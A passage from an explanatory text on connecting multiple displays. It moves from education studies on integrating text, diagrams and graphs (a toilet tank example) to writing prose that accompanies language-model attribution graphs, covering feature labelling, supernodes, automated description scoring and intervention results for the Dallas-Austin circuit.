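In active integration, readers build the combined display themselves. For the tank, the display could start with an unlabelled drawing and graph beside a list of short phrases. Readers would drag "inlet valve" to the right part of the drawing and "outlet valve falls shut" to the lowest point on the graph. The phrases stay where readers drop them, so the page gradually becomes a labelled diagram. Once they have placed every phrase, readers can check their answers and see the solution.

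Bodemer and Ploetzner, in *Encouraging the Active Integration of Information During Learning*, tested this procedure with 84 social science students who had recently taken statistics courses. The material covered topics such as the analysis of variance, in words, algebra and graphics. For ten minutes, the students worked with one of three versions:

- The words and algebra were separate from the graphics, with matching numbers to show what belonged together.
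- The words and algebra were already in place on the graphics.
- The students dragged them into place.

All the students then spent 45 minutes exploring interactive versions of the graphics. On the test that followed, those who had dragged the pieces did better on average than either of the other groups in recall and in both verbal and visual comprehension. Judging from the published statistics, the choice of version accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in scores, which is a large effect for a ten-minute task.

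During the 45 minutes, the program also encouraged half the students to form and test hypotheses about one graphic at a time. This guidance improved only their verbal comprehension.

In a later experiment on simpler material, the benefit was smaller. Bodemer (2004), in *Enhancing Simulation-Based Learning through Active External Integration of Representations*, had 48 students learn about motion from a text, a sketch of a car, and graphs of its position, velocity and acceleration. Half of them dragged the labels into place and half saw the graphs with the labels already there. These are the average shares of questions they answered correctly straight afterwards:

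| Kind of question | Labels already in place | Students dragged the labels |
|---|---|---|
| From text to graph | 74% | 84% |
| From graph to text | 21% | 37% |
| From one graph to another | 55% | 67% |

The dragging group scored higher on every kind of question, but only the difference on graph-to-text questions was significant in the analysis, which also included a second test. These were by far the hardest questions, so there was more room for improvement. The result fits Bodemer's expectation that active integration matters more as the material gets harder. It may also explain why the seventh-graders in Tindall-Ford's geometry experiment learned about as much from text already in place as from text they moved themselves.

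#### What the dragging adds

*External and mental referencing of multiple representations* (Bodemer and Faust, 2006) reports two further experiments that separated dragging from the integrated display it produces. Some students built up an integrated display, others matched the parts on screen without building one, and others followed a prompt to match the parts in their heads. Matching on screen without building the display was no better than matching mentally, which suggests that moving things with a mouse has no special value. Building the display step by step appears to help because each finished match stays on the screen, so readers don't have to keep it in mind.

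An author who can't afford interactive software can therefore ask readers to match the parts mentally, or give them a printed diagram with blank labels to fill in. An author who builds an interactive version should let the pieces stay where readers put them.

According to Cromley, the dragging versions in Bodemer and Faust's heat pump study helped students with more prior knowledge more than those with less. As with Seufert's questions, readers have to know something about the parts before they can place them.

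### Worked examples and practice

A worked example of translation shows how to get from one display to another and gives the reason for each step. For the tank, it could read: "The line turns upward here. Water must now be coming in faster than it leaves. In the drawing, water leaves through the outlet valve, so that valve must have just closed." The reader then does the next translation alone.

A demonstration of how to connect text with diagrams can be visual instead of verbal. Cromley describes an experiment by Mason, Pluchino and Tornatora (2015) in which seventh-graders learned about food chains from text and diagrams. Some first saw where to look on the page and in what order, which helped weaker readers but made no difference to stronger ones. Cromley also found that short, simple strategies work better than elaborate courses in how to combine displays, partly because students actually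 use the simple strategies.

#### Understanding and fluency

Martina Rau, who studies how students learn from visual displays, distinguishes two skills in connecting them. Sense-making means understanding why displays correspond. A pupil with this skill can explain why a circle with three of its four equal parts shaded shows the same number as a point three quarters of the way from 0 to 1 on a number line. Fluency means seeing the correspondence quickly and without effort, as most adults do when they match a clock face to a digital time.

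Rau, Aleven and colleagues (2012), in *Sense Making Alone Doesn’t Do It*, tested support for both in a classroom experiment with 599 pupils in the fourth and fifth grades, of whom 428 completed everything. The pupils spent about ten hours with a program that taught fractions using circles, rectangles and number lines. The researchers built three kinds of exercise:

- **Worked examples:** The pupil completed the last step of a problem solved with a familiar circle or rectangle. A matching problem with a number line then appeared beside it for the pupil to solve.
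- **Linked displays:** The pupil solved the number-line problem while the program updated the circle or rectangle automatically.
- **Sorting:** The pupil dragged a mixture of circles, rectangles and number lines into groups that showed the same fraction.

The worked examples and linked displays supported sense-making, and both ended with questions about how the two displays corresponded. The sorting exercises supported fluency. Different classes of exercise went into different versions of the program, and each pupil used one version. The table gives average scores on the test of conceptual knowledge:

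| Version | Before | The day after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line only | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| All three displays, no help connecting them | 33% | 45% | 48% |
| Worked examples | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Linked displays | 38% | 49% | 51% |
| Sorting | 31% | 37% | 44% |
| Linked displays and sorting | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Worked examples and sorting | 39% | 52% | 58% |

Neither sense-making support nor sorting had a significant effect overall, but the combination of worked examples and sorting did. After adjusting for earlier scores, pupils with this combination did better than those who only sorted (*d* = 0.32), those who had linked displays with sorting (0.26) and those who used only the number line (0.27). None of the versions significantly affected how well pupils carried out calculations.

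These are small effects for ten hours of work. Pupils who saw all three displays without help connecting them gained 15 points by the final test, compared with 19 for the best version. Still, pupils learned more when they had to carry the solution across themselves than when the program's linked displays did it for them, and this comparison is informative because both versions covered the same matches.

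Rau and Wu (2015) also found that combined support worked best in an experiment with 117 undergraduates learning chemistry.

Fluency in matching displays is worth training when readers will use the displays often. A team that reviews attribution graphs every week could practise by matching graphs from many prompts to their intervention tables. Someone who reads a single page about a toilet tank doesn't need to match displays quickly.

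#### Which to practise first

There are reasonable arguments for teaching readers to understand a correspondence before they practise matching, and for the reverse. Readers who understand a correspondence know what to look for when they practise, but once they can match quickly they have more attention left for understanding.

Rau, Aleven and Rummel (2014), in *Sequencing Sense-Making and Fluency-Building Support for Connection Making between Multiple Graphical Representations*, compared giving pupils sense-making support first with giving them fluency-building support first. The study included 74 pupils, and the analysis covered 69 of them. Pupils who started with sense-making did better on a test of fluent matching. They did no better on a test of understanding, and their advantage in applying what they knew about fractions was only marginally significant.

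In the interviews, pupils who did sense-making first averaged about 8.2 correct conceptual remarks each, hardly more than the others' 7.7. The totals, 305 and 245, are further apart because there were 37 pupils in the first group and only 32 in the other.

*Sequencing support for sense making and perceptual induction of connections*, a later paper from Rau's research on chemistry, covers a much larger set of three experiments with 691 undergraduates. Students with high prior knowledge learned more when they started with sense-making, while those with low prior knowledge learned more when they started with quick matching. Sense-making helped students benefit from the matching that followed, but having to switch between the two kinds of exercise kept students with low prior knowledge from taking advantage of this.

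"Explain first, practise later" is therefore not a general rule. For weaker students, staying with one kind of exercise for longer may matter more than the order.

### Drawing a diagram from the text

Readers can also make one of the displays themselves. The author gives them only the written account of the tank, asks them to sketch the parts and how they affect each other, and then shows the finished drawing for comparison. Readers could also sketch the graph from the account or describe the flush from the graph.

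*Optimising learning from interactive visualisations with drawing prompts* (Stieff, Scheiter and Ainsworth) reports that drawing from written text is almost always helpful, but that studies of drawing from interactive visualisations contradict each other. One likely reason is that text leaves the layout to the reader. To draw "the float closes the inlet valve", a reader has to decide how the float and valve are connected. A reader with a picture of the tank can copy the arm that connects them without thinking about what it does.

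In *Fostering Strategy #7*, a guide for science teachers, Leontvey and Shipley (2018) describe two ways that exercises asking learners to connect displays themselves can go wrong. Learners may merge parts of two displays into something incoherent, such as a picture of a water tank in which the line from a graph becomes the water's surface. They may also learn a trick for converting one common format into another without understanding what either shows. Leontvey and Shipley also describe a less demanding exercise, in which learners see one display and choose its match from several others.

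Drawing is therefore worth trying for a short mechanism with a few physical connections. It shouldn't be the default just because it takes more effort. Cromley found that more active tasks, such as drawing, are not consistently better than less active ones, such as filling in blanks.

### What to show first and when to add more

Most of these procedures start with the display that readers know best. Rau's worked examples introduce circles before the number line. *Making Concreteness Fading More Concrete* traces a similar idea to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who proposed in 1966 that learning moves from actions to images to symbols. With the tank, readers could lift the lid and press the handle, then study the drawing, then the graph.

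Some evidence also supports introducing displays one at a time. In the meta-analysis of dynamic visualisations, showing several visualisations in sequence was among the most successful supports. The meta-analysis doesn't settle when to add the next display, but Seufert's account suggests adding the graph once readers can answer a question about the drawing alone, such as what the inlet valve does when the float drops. The drawing should stay visible alongside the graph, since readers can't easily match the two if they have to remember one of them.

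#### When to take a display or a prompt away

Ainsworth's DeFT framework predicts that a constraining display will stop helping once readers understand the display it was meant to help them interpret. The animated car is useful while students still mistake a flat velocity line for a car standing still. Once they read the line correctly, the animation is only an extra thing to watch.

This prediction doesn't apply to the other functions. A table that readers use to look up exact values remains useful however well they understand the graph. If readers have to relate two displays to learn something that neither shows alone, both must stay until they have done so.

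The evidence for removing constraining displays is mostly indirect. Cognitive load theory, which is about the limits of working memory, predicts an "expertise reversal effect", in which support that helps novices does nothing for experts or even hinders them. Cromley's review shows that this doesn't happen reliably. Of ten cases in which an intervention worked better for some learners than others, five favoured learners who were already ahead and four favoured those who were behind.

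*Adaptive support for representational competencies during technology-based problem solving in chemistry* compared teaching software that adapted its support to each student's answers with software that gave support in a fixed sequence. In this ten-week study of 44 undergraduates, those who received adaptive support were less confused, made fewer mistakes and learned more chemistry.

On a published page, readers can test themselves instead. The page could hide the drawing and ask what each part of the line means. Readers who answer correctly can leave the drawing hidden. Prompts, like links, can fade from one example to the next. Early examples can have blanks to fill in, later ones can ask open questions, and the last can have no prompts.

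### A set of prompts for the toilet tank

These three prompts, ordered from easiest to hardest, are for readers who have the cutaway drawing and the graph of the water level and know the names of the parts. The wrong answers are invented, but they are the kinds of mistake students make with other displays.

| Prompt | Good answer | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which point on the graph shows the outlet valve falling shut? | The lowest point, where the line turns upward. | The point where the line goes flat at the end, because a valve shuts there. |
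| Why does the line go flat at the end? Use the drawing. | The water has lifted the float far enough to close the inlet valve, so no more water comes in. | The tank is full. |
| Somebody adjusts the arm so that the float closes the inlet valve at a lower water level. Sketch the graph of the next flush after the tank has settled at that level. | The line starts and ends lower. The lowest point stays where it was, and the rise is as steep as before but stops sooner. | The whole line moves down. |

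A reader who gives the wrong answer to the first prompt has found a valve closing, but it is the inlet valve. Telling this reader to look at the lowest point would correct the answer but not the mistake behind it. A better response is to ask which way the water is moving when each valve closes.

A reader could get "The tank is full" from the graph alone, so this answer, though true and easy to accept, doesn't show that they used the drawing. The author could follow up with the assisting version of the prompt, which has blanks for the valve and for what the float does to it. The author could also ask how the water "knows" when to stop, but that wording may encourage readers to look for a sensor.

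The third prompt is the best test of translation, because readers can't find the answer in either display. Someone who moves the whole line down has understood that the water will be lower but is treating the line as a single object. Different parts of the tank control different stretches of the line. The float sets the level at which the line goes flat, while the outlet valve sets the lowest point, which stays where it was because the outlet valve hasn't been adjusted.

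Cromley reports that learners benefit more from new strategies when they get feedback on how they use them. A page can provide some of this feedback by hiding a good answer under each prompt, along with the typical wrong answer and why it is wrong. For readers who struggle with the first prompt, the hidden text should refer back to the drawing and explain the two valves before they move on to the second prompt.

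## Writing the prose that goes with an attribution graph

The nodes of an attribution graph start out as numbered features, unlike the parts of a toilet tank, which already have names and which a reader can check by lifting the lid. Before anyone can write the explanation, somebody has to label the features, group them into supernodes and choose which paths to describe. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* puts the time needed to fully annotate one graph by hand at one to two hours.

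Every step discards information, and most of the decisions require judgement. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Those diagrams also come from the prompts on which the method gave them satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried, so a new graph will probably be less tidy.

### Labelling the features

A researcher can label a feature using the passages where it is most active, the next words it promotes, and its connections to other features. Ameisen and colleagues find labeling easiest in the early layers, where features often respond to a particular word, and in the late layers, where they often promote one. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

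The text that activates a feature and the words it promotes can suggest different labels. One feature in Haiku's Dallas graph responds to text about landmarks in central Texas, but the next word it promotes most strongly is "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled it "say Austin" because its effect on the answer is what matters for this prompt. Another feature promotes a seemingly unrelated set of words, but it is often active just before the name of a country's capital, so they labelled it "say a capital". The two labels have the same form, and the diagram doesn't show that the first is based on what the feature promotes and the second on where it is active.

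Looking at only one prompt can also mislead the labeller. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma whose right label is "say capital". On the Dallas prompt alone, it looks like a detector for the word "is", because it is active on that word at the end of the prompt. Birardi and Paulo then tested the feature on five more prompts, which a language model had written to vary the content. It was active on "is", "the" and "as", which had in common only that they came just before "capital".

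The person building the explanation usually chooses the labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Lindsey and colleagues call even the human labels "very rough interpretations" and refer readers to the underlying passages for detail. But Ameisen and colleagues report that imperfect labels still reveal much of a graph's structure, so a writer doesn't have to perfect every label before continuing.

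### Grouping them into supernodes

The "capital" supernode in Haiku's graph contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". It also contains one that responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and another that responds to words for "capital city" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German. These features would behave differently on other prompts, but Lindsey and colleagues group them because on this one they all seem to represent the idea of a capital.

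Some features fit their group's name badly. Ameisen and colleagues explain how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. They keep such a feature if one of the things it responds to is relevant to the prompt. Someone who reads only about "the Michael Jordan features" would not know that the group includes these.

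Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts they respond to, the words they promote or the nodes they connect to, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. This is reasonable for drawing a clear figure, but a group chosen to illustrate a claim can't also be independent evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues partly address this problem by fixing their labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention, so they can't keep moving features between groups until the results fit.

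How much should a group include? The Dallas graph for Gemma has both a human answer and an automatic one. Birardi and Paulo started with 1,182 features and compared their automatic grouping with the human one published on Neuronpedia:

| | Human grouping | Automatic grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Influence from prompt to answer that passes through the groups | 0.30 | 0.53 |

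Completeness here is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, weighted by each node's influence. The last row matters more to a writer, because it shows that even a perfect description of every box in the human diagram covers only 30% of the influence that runs from the prompt to the answer. The automatic grouping covers more with only three extra boxes, but each box holds far more features, so its name is likely to be less precise.

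### Choosing the paths to describe

Once the features are in groups, the graph is small enough to list. These are the connections that Lindsey and colleagues describe for Haiku:

```
Dallas, state          ───>  Texas
capital                ───>  say a capital
Texas, say a capital   ───>  say Austin
Texas, say a capital   ───>  Austin (the output)
say Austin             ───>  Austin (the output)
Dallas                 ───>  say Austin   (the shortcut)
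```

The "capital" path runs alongside the "Texas" path. An account that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin is memorable and accurate but incomplete, because it presents a network as a sequence. Saying that the model first finds the state and then determines what kind of answer to give adds an order that isn't in the mechanism. Prose has to mention one path before the other, but a writer can use a word like "separately" or "meanwhile" to show that the order comes only from the writing.

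The shortcut is the easiest path to drop because it complicates the ending. A writer can check how much dropping it matters by comparing the strengths of the paths. In the invented example used earlier to explain pruning, "Dallas" had an influence of 0.31 on "Austin" through "Texas" and 0.13 directly, so a narrative without the shortcut would leave out about 30% of the total. A simple rule is to give a sentence to every path stronger than the weakest one the narrative describes.

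It also helps to write down the expected explanation before looking at the graph. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to choose the last word of a rhyming couplet only on reaching it, by combining features for the rhyme with features for the meaning. Instead, important features for "rabbit", the eventual rhyme, were active in the graph at the line break before the second line. They would have missed this if they had selected only the paths that fitted their first idea.

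Researchers also select which graphs to examine. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and used a language model to rate them for qualities such as hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers reviewed ten by hand and presented two. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", which the model completed with "Fork". This is a good way to find mechanisms worth studying, but examples chosen this way don't reliably show what the model usually does.

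### Writing the Dallas narrative sentence by sentence

Here is a first draft that many people would write:

> The model recognises that Dallas is in Texas. It understands that the question asks for a capital. It then looks up the capital of Texas and answers "Austin". It would do the same for any other state.

The next step is to put each sentence beside the part of the graph it rests on:

| Sentence | Nodes and edges | Is there a counterpart in the graph? |
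|---|---|---|
| The model recognises that Dallas is in Texas. | Dallas → Texas | Partly. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, but no node stands for the fact that one place is in the other. |
| It understands that the question asks for a capital. | capital → say a capital | Partly. The graph has features that promote the names of capitals, but nothing for understanding a question. |
| It then looks up the capital of Texas and answers "Austin". | Texas → say Austin; say a capital → say Austin; say Austin → Austin | Partly. Two groups add to the same result. "Then" and "looks up" suggest a separate search. |
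| It would do the same for any other state. | None | No. The graph covers one prompt. |

Checking in the other direction, from the graph to the draft, reveals several connections that no sentence describes: the contribution of "state" to "Texas", the direct effects of "Texas" and "say a capital" on the output, and the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues draw arrows between supernodes only where the connection is strong, so none of these is a minor detail.

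A second draft can fix most of this:

| Sentence | Nodes and edges |
|---|---|
| 1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features. | Dallas → Texas; state → Texas |
| 2. Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. | capital → say a capital |
| 3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both make "Austin" more likely, partly directly and partly by activating the "say Austin" features. | Texas → Austin; say a capital → Austin; Texas → say Austin; say a capital → say Austin; say Austin → Austin |
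| 4. The "Dallas" features also activate the "say Austin" features without going through "Texas". | Dallas → say Austin |
| 5. So the model gets to "Austin" in two steps, with a shortcut alongside them. | None singly. This interprets sentences 1 to 4. |
| 6. The graph doesn't show why information about Dallas reaches the end of the prompt. | None. This is a limit of the method. |

Every connection in the list now has a sentence, and the second draft repeats the exact names of the boxes so readers can find them. It is duller than the first draft, and a writer could reasonably open with sentence 5 so readers know where the details lead.

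Sentences 5 and 6 have no single counterpart in the graph, which is fine as long as readers can tell. Most narratives need a few such sentences. Ameisen and colleagues include one in their account of the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they "hypothesize" that it works mainly through attention, which the graph doesn't explain. Readers can tell from the word "hypothesize" that they shouldn't look for a matching arrow.

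An edge can show that a feature activates, promotes or suppresses something, but not that it "knows", "decides" or "works out" anything. Those last three verbs invite readers to imagine steps that nobody has found. Writers also tend to leave out suppression because it is awkward to describe. In the Michael Jordan graph, the basketball features both promote "basketball" and suppress "football", so a sentence that mentions only the first effect is incomplete.

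Sentence 3 is the hardest to read because it covers five edges. A writer could split it in two, or merge the direct and indirect effects into "both make 'Austin' more likely" and let the graph show the difference. I expect the shorter version to be better for most newcomers, but a reviewer checking the prose against the arrows needs the full one.

### How ADAG scores a description

Labelling is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models. This requires a way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. Arora and colleagues built ADAG around a prediction test. One model writes a description of a supernode, and a second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how the supernode behaves on some prompts. The description scores higher when the predictions are more accurate.

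Each supernode gets two descriptions. The input description covers which words in the prompt drive the supernode's activity. The output description covers which next words it makes more or less likely. The score for each is the correlation between the true values $x_i$ and the simulator's predictions $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

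Suppose that four words contribute to the activity of a "Texas" supernode as in the second column below. The numbers are invented:

| Word | True contribution | Predicted from "cities in Texas" | Predicted from "words about government" |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| state | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| containing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dallas | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.97** | **−0.46** |

The first description misses the small contribution from "state" but still scores close to 1. The second points the simulator at the wrong words and scores below zero.

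Arora and colleagues compared machine descriptions with those of an expert, who saw the same information, on eight supernodes that people had put together by hand for the Dallas prompt in Llama:

| Supernode | Input: machine | Input: human | Output: machine | Output: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
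| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| **Mean** | **0.774** | **0.779** | **0.812** | **0.648** |

On average, the machine matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs. But the comparison favours the machine in two ways. Its score is the best of 20 attempts, while the expert apparently had one. For outputs, the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so the descriptions may have been phrased in a way that suited it. The averages are also rough because they cover only eight supernodes from one circuit.

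Although the two nearly tied on inputs overall, the expert did better on all three "say" supernodes. The largest gap was on "say Austin", where the machine scored 0.437 and the expert 0.665. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so the machine's description accounted for about 19% of the variation in what drives this supernode, and the expert's for about 44%.

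A likely reason is that people define a "say" supernode by what it promotes. Its members, such as the Haiku feature for landmarks in central Texas, can respond to quite different things, so no short description of their inputs fits them all. The machine's input descriptions averaged 0.57 for the three "say" supernodes and 0.90 for the other five. This is a problem for the Dallas narrative because the two-step route and the shortcut both pass through "say Austin", so an account that relied on the machine's input description would be weakest where the two paths meet.

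### Automating the grouping as well

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model to group features as well as describe them. The model first describes each feature, then sorts the 50 most influential into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge, rename and drop groups. The researchers tried this on 100 prompts about capitals, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline left them ungrouped, and in the third, the pruned graph didn't contain any.

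This is an impressive result for a pipeline that costs a few cents. It shows that the pipeline can find the "Texas" box, but not that it can describe the mechanism. The pipeline ignores the connections between features, their layers and their positions in the prompt, so somebody still has to go back to the graph to find the order of the steps and any shortcut. The mechanism was also already well known. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found.

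The pipeline's groups also compared well with human groups on 15 other graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and picked which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for the pipeline's groups of similar size. In another test, it picked the five text passages out of ten that activated the group, and the scores were almost identical, at 81.8% and 81.7%. The pipeline's groups did better only in the test that uses feature descriptions, and the pipeline had sorted features by those same descriptions. People can group features by their role in the graph, which that test doesn't measure.

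Automation still involves editorial decisions, but they are written down in the instructions to the language model. The instructions limit names to five words, keep "Texas" separate from "say Texas", and leave out most features for grammar. They also exclude groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the answer, except for competing answers and close neighbours. This filtering makes the graph readable, but it could also remove evidence that the model being studied was doing something unexpected.

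Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, labels features by fixed rules. It records how each feature responds to four or five related prompts, then uses thresholds to assign the feature one of four roles, such as a detector for one word or a promoter of a next word. Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to the threshold that produced it. But they adjusted the thresholds by hand on pilot graphs and haven't measured how much the groups change when the thresholds do. They tested the method only on two-step factual questions, and the list of English function words it uses doesn't carry over well to French.

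In ADAG, an algorithm sorts the units into groups, but the researchers choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals prompts. Arora and colleagues treat very unequal groups as a fault, although a mechanism may not divide evenly. Their main diagram for the Dallas prompt shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups. The grouping also produced a single group labeled "Dallas Texas", so a writer working from the diagram couldn't describe a step from a "Dallas" group to a "Texas" group.

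### Why a high score doesn't guarantee a useful label

A description can be excellent for the simulator and poor for the reader, because they use it differently. The simulator predicts numbers from one description at a time. The reader has to match a phrase in the prose to the right box among many and work out how that box relates to the others.

Some of ADAG's descriptions are hard for a person to use. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring candidate, and for one group that candidate begins "occurrences of specific state names that contain 'ill'". A simulator may be able to use this description, but few readers could match it to a sentence about state capitals.

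Readers don't normally see the full descriptions anyway. Another language model condenses each pair into a label of a few words, and the scores apply to the descriptions it started from. The short labels can go wrong in their own way, as these examples from the capitals prompts illustrate:

| Group | Label in the list of experiments | Label in the list of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | capital city first token | capital cities |
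| C7 | capital city initiation | capital initials |
| C13 | Oklahoma Tulsa | Ohio Oklahoma |

Even if each label summarizes its group fairly, a reader who sees "capital city first token" in one list and "capital initials" in the other would naturally take them for the same group, when they are C2 and C7. Only the group numbers prevent this mistake. Students who match displays by shared words would wrongly match these two, and the problem can't show up in the prediction scores because the simulator never compares two groups.

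An author who uses automatic labels should treat them as a first draft and make sure the final ones are different enough to tell apart. To check this quickly, the author can give a colleague the sentences and the list of labels and ask which label each sentence is about. If the colleague mixes up two labels, a higher prediction score for either won't make them easier to tell apart.

### When the prose and the graph share a mistake

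Using the same labels in the prose and the graph makes them easier to connect, but any mistake in a label then appears in both. Suppose the "Texas" supernode actually responds to southern states in general. If the prose also refers to "the 'Texas' features", a careful reader who compares it with the graph can confirm only that the author copied the label correctly.

The same applies to grouping and selection. If the author left the shortcut out of the diagram and then wrote the narrative from the diagram, the shortcut would be missing from both. A narrative written this way would also repeat the wrong label on the addition feature, "the sum ends in 5".

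Knowing the prompt makes these mistakes more likely. A labeller who has just read "the capital of the state containing Dallas" expects to find Texas and may see it in features that are only loosely related. This applies to language models as well as people. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives its model the prompt and the three most likely answers, but instructs it to take group names from the feature descriptions, not the prompt.

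As a precaution, a second person can label the important features from their text passages alone, without seeing the prompt, the graph or the first set of labels. If that person writes "southern states" where the author wrote "Texas", the author can run the features on prompts about Georgia and Alabama to find out which label is right. Probe prompting applies the same idea to every feature by requiring its label to fit on several prompts.

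Neither precaution can detect a path that exists in the replacement model but not in the original model. Even with perfect labels, the graph and the prose would then both describe the wrong mechanism, and only an experiment on the original model could reveal the error.

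## Setting intervention results beside the graph and the prose

The graph and the prose can share a mistake that only an experiment on the original model will expose. But the experiment is a weak test if the author decides what the result means after seeing it. When suppressing the "Texas" features produces "Albany", the author can write that the features supply the state. Had it produced "Houston", the author could have written that they distinguish between cities in Texas. Because an explanation written afterwards can fit almost any output, the author has to commit to a prediction before running the experiment.

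### Writing the predictions first

1. Fix the labels and groups, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and leave them alone until the results are in.
2. Write down what the graph predicts for each intervention and, separately, what the prose predicts.
3. Decide how close a result has to come to count as agreement.
4. Run the intervention on the original model, and run the controls.
5. Print every prediction next to its result, including the failures.

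The graph and the prose need separate predictions because they imply different results. The graph implies only that "Austin" will become less likely without "Texas". The sentence "the model finds the state, then that state's capital" also implies that another capital will replace "Austin". If the model produced "Houston" instead, the result would match the graph but contradict the prose.

How closely a display must match the intervention results depends on how specific the display is. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions, whose observed effects it must predict within a stated tolerance. A diagram without numbers on its arrows can predict only the direction of a change, but its author could still decide in advance that, say, a drop of less than ten percentage points won't count.

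Controls show how much the output changes for reasons unrelated to the claim. The obvious control is the unmodified model. But if the edit passes the model's activations through an imitation and back, the imitation's errors can also change the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore includes a run that passes the activations through the imitation and back without editing any feature, and measures effects relative to that run.

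A comparison with changes that shouldn't mean anything is also useful. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares attribution graphs before and after someone edits a fact in the model. A median of only 13% of the nodes that seemed to gain strength, and 8% of those that seemed to lose it, passed a threshold set by a null comparison.

The author also has to report the strength of the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply a feature's original activation by −1. In their acronym example, doing this to the "say _A" supernode hardly changed the answer, but using a factor of −5 did change it. That supernode contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. A small effect at one strength therefore doesn't show that a group is unimportant. But a feature's activation never normally falls below zero, so an effect that appears only at −5 is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention.

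Ameisen and colleagues draw the intervention results onto the supernode diagram. Each box shows how much of its original activity remains, and in their summary plots an orange outline marks the boxes where they expected a change. Readers can then compare prediction and result in one place. A separate table can still list the model's outputs.

### Working through the capitals results

Arora and colleagues switched off each group in their Dallas graph for Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, and published the five most likely next tokens. The groups consist of the model's own neurons, and switching one off means setting those neurons to zero. They didn't publish predictions, so the ones below are what the two-step account would have implied:

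| Group switched off | Graph predicts | Prose predicts | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Austin 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" less likely | Another state's capital | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | "Austin" less likely | The state, or something else that isn't a capital | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Oklahoma Tulsa" | Little change | Little change | Austin 96.5% |

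Both of the graph's main predictions came true, and the comparison with other groups makes this more convincing. Of the 25 groups, 22 left "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4% when removed, so a drop to 52.7% isn't just the effect of removing a few neurons.

The "Dallas Texas" result supports the claim that this group helps determine which state's capital the model gives. "Atlanta" fits the prose, since it is the capital of Georgia. "Oklahoma" is harder to score because it could be the state or the start of "Oklahoma City", its capital. Letting the model produce one more word would show which it is.

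The result doesn't explain why "Austin" is still the most likely answer. The cause could be the shortcut from "Dallas" or neurons that stand for Texas but were left out of the group. The experiment also can't test the step from Dallas to Texas, because the group combines the two. Evidence for that step has to come from elsewhere. In Haiku, for example, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features and found that the "Texas" features became less active while "say a capital" hardly changed.

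Switching off the "capital city" group supports the claim that the model needs it to get from a state to its capital. But it doesn't establish that "Texas" was an intermediate step, because the model could be outputting a word it associates with Dallas. Replacing "Texas" with another state is a better test, since the association with Dallas can't explain the new answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features in Haiku with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't American states also worked, but required a stronger intervention.

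#### Checking other prompts

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on prompts whose correct answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. They don't give the unmodified outputs for these, but most groups made so little difference that the approximate figures are clear:

| Correct answer | Approximate output before | "capital city" group off | Group named after the state off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Austin 96.5% | Texas 93.4% | Austin 52.7% |
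| Sacramento | Sacramento 93% | California 87.1% | Sacramento 89.1% |
| Atlanta | Georgia 63%, Atlanta 34% | Georgia 96.5% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |

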